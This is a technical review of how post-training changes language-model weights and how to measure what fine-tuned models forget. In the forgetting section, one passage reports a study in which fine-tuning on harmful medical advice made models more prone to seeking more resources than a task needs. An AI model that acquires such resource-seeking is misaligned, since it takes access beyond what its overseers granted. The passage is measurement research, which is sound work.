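*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that, relative to their original size, MLP matrices changed more on average than attention matrices. The gate matrices changed especially strongly.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, examined what kind of change occurred in each matrix. They compared each of four base models with an instruct version and a reasoning version. DeepSeek made all four reasoning versions by SFT on long worked answers from its larger R1 model.

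Within each matrix, post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor. That factor hardly varied from layer to layer, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every matrix type in every post-trained model. The table gives the average factor for the attention output matrix and the range of averages for the other six types (query, key, value and the three MLP matrices).

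| Base model | Instruct, other six | Instruct, attention output | Reasoning, other six | Reasoning, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

Two base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data did not show this regularity. Their factors averaged 0.63 to 0.73, with standard deviations of up to 0.17.

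A factor very close to 1 mostly confirms that the update was small, because a small update can't move any singular value far. The factor of 0.9 in the Qwen math models is more informative, because it means that an update with a relative size of 10% can consist largely of uniform shrinkage. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so shrinking both by about 9% reduces the scores by about 18% and spreads attention more evenly. He and Cao compare this to raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random. The shrinkage may simply come from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, although a total of 10% would take a long or aggressive run.

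To test how much the singular values matter, He and Cao replaced those of each post-trained model with the base model's, multiplied by one constant per matrix type. The 1.5B instruct model's score on GSM8K rose from 85.1% to 85.6%, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 30.4% to 26.0%. When they used singular values from the differently pretrained model instead, every score fell to zero. So most of what these models learned in post-training lies in the singular vectors of their matrices rather than the singular values.

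The attention output matrix of the reasoning models grows in scale by a factor of about 1.4, while the other matrices change little. He and Cao suggest that the larger scale makes the models more confident in a few tokens and less likely to stop, which would lengthen their reasoning. But all four reasoning models come from DeepSeek, so the increase may result from that company's training recipe and have little to do with reasoning.

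He and Cao's other main finding concerns rotation. The product $U_0^\top U_1$ records how a matrix's output directions turned during post-training, and $V_0^\top V_1$ does the same for its input directions. The two products were nearly equal, so a single rotation $Q$ and a single factor $\alpha$ describe most of the change:

$$W_1 \approx (U_0 Q)(\alpha \Sigma_0)(V_0 Q)^\top$$

When He and Cao undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, the models produced nonsense and scored zero. Replacing it with the rotation from the other side restored most of the lost performance, and the 1.5B instruct model scored 84.5% on GSM8K. He and Cao infer that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the models learned in post-training.

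Almost any small change to a matrix would produce this match. For example, replacing only the upper-right zero with 0.02 in the earlier matrix, which has 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal, turns the principal input direction by 32.0° and the principal output direction by 31.4°. Both turns are large because the singular values are nearly equal. The two turns differ by only 0.6° because their difference depends on the size of the change relative to the singular values, which are about a hundred times larger than the gap between them.

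Small random noise should therefore also produce matched rotations. He and Cao's comparison with a differently pretrained model doesn't rule this out, because those two models differ greatly. The same algebra explains the collapse, since undoing only one of two large matched rotations leaves a matrix far from both the base matrix and the post-trained one.

The directions with the largest singular values rotated least. Wide gaps between those values would also produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show that RL updates avoid the principal directions.

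Each normalization layer holds a single vector of weights, and its direction changed very little. The cosine similarity between the base and post-trained vectors was 1 in the vast majority of cases, although their lengths varied somewhat. In the output head, the input and output rotations matched less closely for some directions. He and Cao attribute this to the head's position, where the training signal acts on it directly.

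The main evidence on embeddings comes from *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), in which Chen, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instruction examples, four-fifths of them focused on Tibetan. (The abstract attributes the weight analysis to Qwen3-4B instead.) In both stages, the embeddings and the output head changed most, followed by MLP gate matrices in the middle and later layers. After the first stage, the average change per component had a norm of 2.29, and the largest had a norm of 28.6.

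This ranking exaggerates the difference because Chen and colleagues compared raw norms. The embedding matrix of either Qwen model has roughly 15 times as many weights as a gate matrix, so the same change per weight produces a norm nearly four times as large. Both models, as released, also use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output head, so the two largest changes are probably the same change counted twice.

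Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of about 1.0 between the layer-by-layer sizes of the changes in the two stages, and they conclude that SFT consolidated what the model had learned in the first stage. But changes of the same size can point in different directions. And if they measured both changes from the base model, the later change includes the earlier one, which alone would produce a high correlation.

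### How the training data could account for the differences

There is still good reason to expect large embedding changes when a model learns a new language. A token's input embedding receives a training signal only when the token appears in the text. Tibetan tokens were presumably rare in pretraining, so their embeddings were still poorly trained, and the new texts used them constantly. The output head also had to make Tibetan tokens much more likely. English instruction data, by contrast, mostly uses tokens the base model already knows well. Training on it has to change how the model responds to a request, which is computed in the layers between the input embeddings and the output head.

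This account fits both the Tibetan results and those for Llama, but no one has tested it in a controlled comparison. Sun and colleagues compared only attention and MLP matrices, and Zhao and colleagues measured only attention, so neither study could have found a large change in the embeddings. The studies also used different models, learning rates and measures. Even within the Tibetan study, the instruction stage moved the weights about a sixth as much as the first stage, but it also used a fifth of the learning rate and fewer texts, so the type of data is only one possible reason for the difference.

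A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a base model on Tibetan text and another on English instructions, with identical settings, and compare the change per weight. For an unknown fine-tune, checking which rows of the embedding matrix changed is useful because each row belongs to one token. A large change confined to Tibetan tokens would be strong evidence of Tibetan training data.

### Whether the parts that move most matter most

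Li and colleagues compared the layers that changed most with the layers that mattered most for a task. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on judging sentiment, answering questions and translating from English to French. To measure change, they used KL divergence to compare attention patterns and checked how easily the correct output could be read from each layer.

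They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components of the fine-tuned model. It uses a normal input $x$ and a corrupted copy $x'$ that lacks the crucial information, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. The score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \Delta a_v\big]\Big|$$

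where $L$ is the model's margin in favor of the correct answer, $a_v$ is the activation at $v$ and $\Delta a_v$ is how much that activation changes when $u$ receives the corrupted input. A connection scores highly if the corruption changes the activation a lot and the margin is sensitive to that change.

The formula treats these effects as linear, so Li and colleagues also replaced the activations directly. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The scores therefore identify connections that matter more than most, but the rest of the network also contributes substantially to performance.

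Important connections clustered in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak but give no coefficient. They measured changes in attention patterns and representations, not in weights, and only in models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

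This kind of mismatch is plausible because an attention head can shift from one irrelevant word to another without affecting the answer, and a component that already worked well in the base model needs little change.

Sun and colleagues tested the importance of weight changes more directly by copying selected weights from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model. Before doing so, they found a direction in the tuned model's activations that corresponds to an instruction such as writing entirely in capital letters. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models each transplant closed:

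$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights in } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

Here $c$ is one attention head or one MLP neuron, and $F$ is the similarity between the model's activation and the instruction direction. A score of 0 means the transplant had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap.

Of the components before the measurement layer, MLP neurons in shallow layers worked best when transplanted from the tuned model into the base model. Disabling a few attention heads in the middle layers of the tuned model badly damaged its performance, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little. This suggests that the heads pass on a signal that the shallow neurons create. Neurons in later layers also mattered, apparently by turning the signal into text. Copying the highest-ranked 5% of heads and neurons recovered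 a substantial part of the instruction-following ability.

Weight changes in early layers can therefore matter even where the two models' representations differ little. Anyone who examines only the layers with the lowest CKA could miss them. The result covers only six kinds of instruction, which Sun and colleagues chose because they could find a reliable direction for each, so it may not extend to abilities such as mathematics.

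Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at unrelated tasks, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. When they froze the shared components during training to protect the other task, performance on that task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. They do not report what happens when an equal number of random components is frozen, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights.

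### Reuse of pretrained mechanisms

If an important component barely changed, the fine-tuned model may be using a mechanism that the base model already had. Prakash and colleagues made an early case for this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a study of entity tracking, the ability to follow facts such as which box holds the apple. According to Li and colleagues, the study showed that fine-tuning can preserve and strengthen an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. In such a case, a search limited to the weights that moved would miss most of that mechanism.

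Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a similar idea on models that reason at length before answering. They tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning version from a small set of reasoning steps that the base model can already perform and a rule for when to use each one.

To find the steps, the researchers collected reasoning texts from the reasoning model and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few features from a fixed set. They chose sets of only 5 to 15 features, each standing for a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. When they retrained one of these autoencoders with different random seeds, 93% of the features matched on average.

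For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token when added to the base model's activations at about 37% of its depth. In the combined system, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

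The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the combined system closes. If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the combined system 70%, it has recovered 75% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K and two sets of harder mathematics problems:

| Reasoning models | Training | Average share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models | RL | about 76% |
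| Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | SFT on R1's answers | about 11% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | about 20% |

In the RL-trained pairs, the system added a vector at only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. So few vectors can't hold much mathematical knowledge, which is good evidence that most of the skill in these pairs was reused from the base model.

The reasoning model ran throughout, marking where the base model was about to depart from it and choosing the type of step to take, so the result doesn't show that the base models could have reasoned this well alone. This guidance may contribute a lot, since knowing when to check a calculation is part of being good at mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues accept this division of labor and argue that RL mainly taught the timing.

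Their other conclusion, that SFT on another model's answers installs new mechanisms, is less well supported. A failed reconstruction shows only that these vectors could not reproduce the change. Recovery was near zero for the two smallest DeepSeek models but 15% to 20% for those with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, so a fixed difference between RL and SFT can't fully explain the results. He and Cao also examined three of the four DeepSeek models and found the attention output matrices scaled up by a factor of about 1.4 throughout the network. A vector added at a single layer may be unable to reproduce such a change, whether or not the model has learned a new way to reason.

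## How supervised training, reinforcement learning and adapters change the weights differently

Reinforcement learning usually leaves far more stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, but researchers disagree about why. LoRA adapters can change every weight in a matrix, though only along a few directions.

### Sparse updates after RL

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. RL, which here includes preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps of RL. The weights that RL changed were spread over nearly all layers and matrices, and the updates had almost full rank.

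An update can be both sparse and full rank. Compare these two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0&0&0\\0&0.01&0&0\\0&0&0.01&0\\0&0&0&0.01\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\\0.01&0.01&0.01&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The left update changes only 4 of 16 weights, but no row is a combination of the others, so its rank is 4. The right update changes all 16, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix, an update that changes only the diagonal has full rank but affects just 0.02% of the weights. Scattered changes will therefore almost always have full rank, whatever the model learned.

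Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered. They repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. With DPO, the model trained this way averaged 41.9 over five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, an on-policy RL method, it scored 72.2 on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.8. The final weights also nearly matched those of full training.

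So training did not need to change the frozen weights. But the researchers could choose the subset only after finishing a full run. Other subsets might have worked too, since Morris and colleagues got a large gain from training only 13 parameters.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of weight updates mainly to the source of the training answers. SFT on correct answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from an RL run made little difference, with 68.8% unchanged instead of 69.8%. If they are right, whether the data is on-policy predicts sparsity better than whether the training is RL or SFT. But some of these figures come from public checkpoints whose training differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

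### Corrected counts and overlapping runs

With the relative test described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

The choice of test matters a lot, even on identical files. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the older absolute tolerance on two models that Zhu and colleagues also counted. Mukherjee and colleagues give counts for their own models at a much stricter tolerance, 0.00000001.

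| RL-trained model | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-7B, preference-trained | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

No single correction factor can convert the old figures, because the third model's figure drops by 28 points while the last model's hardly changes. The contrast between RL and SFT still holds in Zhu and colleagues' counts, but Wu and colleagues list exceptions. At the looser tolerance, one of their SFT models has 60.4% of its weights unchanged, and one of their RL models has only 46.5%.

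Zhu and colleagues then asked whether separate runs change the same weights. They took five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on different data and with different algorithms. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of weights that two runs changed, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap in the query matrix of one middle layer was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Chance overlap is high because each run changed about half of the weights or more. The changes also formed stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar agreement between two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed. Each run changed about 60% of the weights the other changed, compared with 37% expected by chance.

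The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. But a small weight needs a smaller step to reach a new bf16 value, and all the runs started from the same weights, so some excess overlap would appear even if every weight were equally likely to get an update of a given size. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain both the sparsity and the overlap with three "gates" that each RL update passes through.

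The first gate is a limit on KL divergence. On-policy RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so each step keeps the new output distribution close to the old one. If the KL divergence of a step is at most $K$, and $K$ is small, then approximately

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to movement in any direction the step can use. This limit exists even without an explicit KL penalty, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that removing the penalty hardly mattered. But it may be very loose, since $\mu$ is tiny if some of those directions barely affect the outputs. It also applies to single steps. In Zhu and colleagues' own run without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew steadily.

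The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which is supposed to steer updates away from the principal directions. The supporting mathematics bounds how far the leading $k$ directions can turn:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. This bound applies to any small update, including one from SFT, so it can't show that RL avoids principal directions.

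The evidence for steering comes from "principal weights", the largest entries in a reconstruction of the matrix from its leading singular directions. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and less often still when Zhu and colleagues excluded those whose actual values were small. But the remaining weights are mostly large, and bf16 rounding makes large weights the hardest to change. Rounding could therefore produce the same result without any steering.

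The third gate, precision, is the bf16 rounding described earlier. Most of the sparsity disappears at higher learning rates, which supports this gate and counts against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that about 70% of weights are never touched during training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* provides more direct evidence. At each RL step, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Sparsity was lowest around step 20, just as the learning rate finished its initial rise. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also uses the three-gate account to explain how an almost dense fp32 update can become about 99% sparse in bf16.

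Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because the fp32 master copy preserves small steps until they add up. But the steps add up this way only if they keep pointing in the same direction. A weight that takes 3,000 steps of 0.000001, each up or down at random, typically ends up about 0.00005 from where it started. That would change the bf16 value of most weights near 0.005, which need to move only about 0.000015, but of few weights near 0.05, which need to move about 0.00012. Random steps and rounding could therefore leave many weights unchanged after a long run, especially the large ones, without any effect from the model's geometry.

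### The rotated weights and the frozen weights

To test the role of geometry, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They rotated the value matrix and applied a canceling rotation to the attention output matrix. In one layer they also reordered the attention heads. They then trained the altered model with RL. The overlap with an ordinary run dropped to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others.

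This is good evidence that the locations of the changes depend on how the pretrained model stores its function. It is weaker evidence that training steers changes away from principal directions, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are large or small, so rounding alone predicts the same drop. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, which would lower a position-by-position overlap even if training changed the same heads. Repeating the comparison on fp32 master copies, with weights ranked by how far they moved, could separate these explanations.

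Another experiment asked which weights are useful for RL. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different parts frozen and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Other half | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Random 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The principal half came last both times, as the theory predicts, but it trailed the other half by only about 1.5 points. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of that gap is noise.

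### An explanation based on sensitivity

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a different account. They measure how sensitive the model's own answers are to each weight, a quantity known as the diagonal Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

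The average gradient $g_i$ for a weight provably satisfies $|g_i| \le c\sqrt{F_i}$. In RL, $c$ reflects how much rewards vary between answers. In SFT, $c$ reflects the mismatch between the example answers and the model's own, and it can be very large when the model assigns the examples very low probability. A low $F_i$ therefore restricts the gradient much more tightly in RL than in SFT on such examples.

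Many weights have low sensitivity because they affect the scores of all the likely next tokens about equally. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If those are the only likely continuations, the weight's sensitivity at that point is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then trained only a fixed set of the most sensitive weights. Training 0.1% of the model, about 1.7 million weights, recovered 85% of the gain from full RL, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. This test is stronger than Mukherjee and colleagues' test in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues selected the weights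 before training.

Sensitivity still doesn't fully explain the sparse files, because the usual optimizer can move a weight with consistently small gradients as far as one with large gradients. Sensitivity is a better predictor of which weights are useful to train than of which weights will have changed by the end of training.

### The study that found 98% changed

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report that about 98% of Qwen3-14B's weights changed under every method they examined: 97.83% after SFT on short answers, 97.80% after SFT on long reasoning and 97.81% after RL. Zhu and colleagues, apparently using the same public RL and long-reasoning SFT checkpoints, found that 31.7% of weights changed after RL and 81.2% after SFT.

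Mismatched number formats could account for part of the disagreement, since Bai and colleagues' main text doesn't state a format or a tolerance.

But a format mismatch would not explain why all three updates were almost the same size, with total magnitudes of 29,462, 29,034 and 29,134. The SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL run, so even if each RL step included four weight updates, SFT could have moved a typical weight about 12 times as far. The same share of normalization weights, 55.23%, also changed in all three models.

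The most likely explanation is that Bai and colleagues subtracted the wrong reference model, perhaps the post-trained Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-14B-Base. All three comparisons would then contain the same large difference, which would hide the effects of the training being studied. The reported number of changed weights also looks wrong, because 1.44 billion is about a tenth of a 14-billion-weight model. Unless someone reproduces the result with identified checkpoints and formats, it is weak evidence against sparse RL updates and for Bai and colleagues' conclusion that SFT and RL change a similar share of the weights.

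### Whether SFT distorts the spectrum

Zhu and colleagues also claim that SFT distorts a weight matrix's singular values and rotates its leading directions, while RL preserves both. This seems to conflict with He and Cao's finding that post-training, including SFT, multiplies nearly all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor.

The two groups measured different things. Zhu and colleagues' normalized shift counts any change in the singular values, including a uniform one. If every singular value shrinks by 10%, the shift is 10%, although their proportions stay the same. Both groups examined DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-weight model. Uniform scaling by He and Cao's average factors for that model would alone produce shifts of 3% to 5% in most matrix types and 36% in the attention output matrix. Removing the best common factor first would measure the change in shape:

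$$\min_\alpha \frac{\|\sigma(W_1) - \alpha\,\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

The findings on rotation are also compatible, because the input and output directions can turn a long way together. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the leading directions turned, whereas He and Cao examined whether the input and output directions turned together.

It is unclear whether SFT turns the leading directions more because of its objective or because it makes larger updates. Zhu and colleagues matched the Qwen3-14B models on mathematics scores but not on update size, and the learning rates differed 50-fold. Rescaling the SFT and RL updates to the same norm before comparing the angles would give a clearer answer.

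### Merging RL-trained models

Model merging combines separately trained models without further training. A simple version adds their weight updates to a shared base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\Delta\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_2)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is the average of the two models. Wu and colleagues found that the sparse updates from RL were harder to combine than those from SFT, although sparse updates might be expected to conflict less. They merged two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, did the same with two RL models of that size, and tested the results on GSM8K. With every standard method they tried, the merged SFT model scored above the average of its two parents, while the merged RL model scored below the average of its parents.

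The updates of two RL models had a cosine similarity close to zero in nearly every layer. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL runs tend to change the same weights, because two updates can change the same weights and still have a cosine similarity of zero, as (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) do.

Wu and colleagues blame the failure on these nearly orthogonal updates, which they call a "sparsity curse". Orthogonality alone doesn't explain it, because two updates that change different weights are also orthogonal, and adding them would preserve both in full. But averaging halves any change that only one model made, which could weaken both models' skills. The SFT parents also had more room to improve because their scores were fairly low. The comparison included only one pair of each kind, so it's too early to say that RL models in general merge badly.

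Their remedy, SAR-Merging, uses Fisher information to favor the more sensitive change when both models changed the same weight. It then drops small changes and rescales the rest. Wu and colleagues report that it clearly outperforms existing methods on mathematics and coding.

### Intruder dimensions in LoRA

After a LoRA adapter trained with SFT is merged, the weight matrix can have strong singular directions that do not resemble any direction in the base matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) calls these intruder dimensions and reports that full fine-tuning to the same performance produced none.

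To find intruders, compute the SVD of the tuned matrix and take its leading singular vectors, for example the top ten. A vector $y$ is an intruder if

$$\max_i |\langle y, u_i \rangle| < 0.5$$

where the $u_i$ are all the singular vectors of the base matrix on the same side and 0.5 is a chosen cutoff. When those vectors span the whole space, $y$ can't be orthogonal to all of them. It is instead a thin mixture of many. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the base directions has a cosine of only 0.016 with each.

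Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by reducing their singular values after training. The models forgot less and lost little performance on the new task. When they trained models on six tasks in sequence, the LoRA models accumulated intruders, and their performance on earlier tasks fell faster than that of fully fine-tuned models. The LoRA models with the lowest ranks had the most intruders and deteriorated the most.

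Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders should appear. They multiply a finished adapter by a strength $s$, with $s = 1$ for the adapter as trained, and predict an intruder once $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

The denominator is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. The numerator $\bar\theta$ is a critical strength calculated from the singular values of the base matrix alone. If $\bar\theta$ is 10 and the adapter's strongest direction has strength 5, then $s^*$ is 2, so the adapter creates no intruder as trained but would create one if its strength doubled.

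Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA concentrates its update in at most $r$ directions, so one of them can become strong enough to cross the threshold. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread the update over roughly 350 to 385 directions, and the strongest reached less than 1% of the threshold in a typical layer.

Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one for 82% of matrices. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold scores 83%, but requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula did better at distinguishing matrices with intruders from those without, ranking them correctly about 89% of the time when given one of each. Intruders tended to appear at strengths lower than predicted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

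With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in none of OLMo 2's adapted matrices, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen and Llama, and 91% of those in Mistral-7B.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether intruders are linked to forgetting when the size of the update is held constant. They applied the Mistral adapter at double strength, either only in the layers predicted to be above the threshold or only in the others, with the same total norm. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a higher value means worse prediction. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the layers above the threshold and to 39 with the others. For Qwen and Llama, the layers above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as the others. Intruders therefore seem to contribute to forgetting beyond the effect of update size, but the extreme Mistral result is not typical.

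For Mistral at normal strength, capping the adapter in each layer according to its threshold cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting the new task. Using the same cap in all layers worked about equally well, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12. The formula may therefore be most useful for identifying fragile models, since lowering the learning rate is enough to limit the damage. Halving the learning rate made little difference for Qwen, which was already well below its threshold.

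Xie and Alanwar trained their own adapters only with SFT, so their results don't show how often RL leaves intruders. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters with RL, comparing ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the weight matrix's principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear benefit and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. Zhu and colleagues take this as further evidence that RL works best away from the principal directions. But $B$ starts at zero in ordinary LoRA, while both of PiSSA's matrices start with substantial values, so the same learning rate can move the combined weights further at first. PiSSA may have collapsed because its steps were too large, regardless of their direction.

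## Measuring what a model has forgotten

In a retention test, developers give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions to find out which abilities the new training has weakened. They should settle the test's details before training, because anyone who has seen the scores can easily end up choosing questions that support the conclusion they prefer.

### Choosing the questions

*InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, tests abilities outside the new task on fixed subsets of five benchmarks: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 (mathematics), BBH (mixed reasoning) and HumanEval+ (Python programming). It reports the mean decline and the largest single decline. Both are needed because a 10-point loss on one benchmark lowers the mean of five by only 2 points.

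None of the five focuses on Spanish or on refusing dangerous requests, so the hospital in the earlier example would have to add tests for both. It should also test skills close to the new task, such as summarizing other medical records, since Li and colleagues found that forgetting tended to be worse between tasks that share important components.

A broad test can miss damage if the developer looks only at the total score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and measured seven tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. In a preliminary run, the overall score did not change, although resource-seeking had worsened by about 18 points. Results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B showed no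 detectable change on this measure with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice.

Dropping benchmarks after seeing the results biases the test. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) left out two commonsense benchmarks on the grounds that their scores had improved and so did not reflect forgetting. But a model can score higher overall and still miss questions it used to get right, and if only declines count, random variation can only add to the measured forgetting. The mean decline in *InstructReplay* has a similar bias because it counts every improvement as zero. If a model's ability on five benchmarks hasn't changed, but each score moves up or down by 1 point at random, the mean decline will be half a point on average.

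The developer should also split the questions into two parts, using one to compare checkpoints and settings and keeping the other for a single final test. The checkpoint that scores best in the comparison was probably helped by random error, so its score tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent random errors of about 2 points, the top one will look about 3 points better than it is. Neither part should appear in the training data. The prompts, sampling settings, length limit and answer-reading program should stay fixed.

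### Lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly before training and 138 after. The average has fallen by one point, but the individual answers changed much more:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 118 | 22 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 40 |

The model lost 22 correct answers and gained 20, but the gains don't necessarily offset the losses. If it forgot a safe drug dose, for example, learning a new fact about chemistry would not make up for that.

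Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the two kinds of change separately. With $a_i = 1$ for a right answer to question $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, forgetting $F$ and backward transfer $BT$ are

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1,\ a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 0,\ a_i^{\text{post}} = 1\}$$

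In the example, $F$ is 11% and $BT$ is 10%.

### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some lost answers were only lucky guesses. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options whenever it does not know the answer, it makes one right guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. Lucky guesses then make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions, where $\bar a$ is its accuracy. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

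$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

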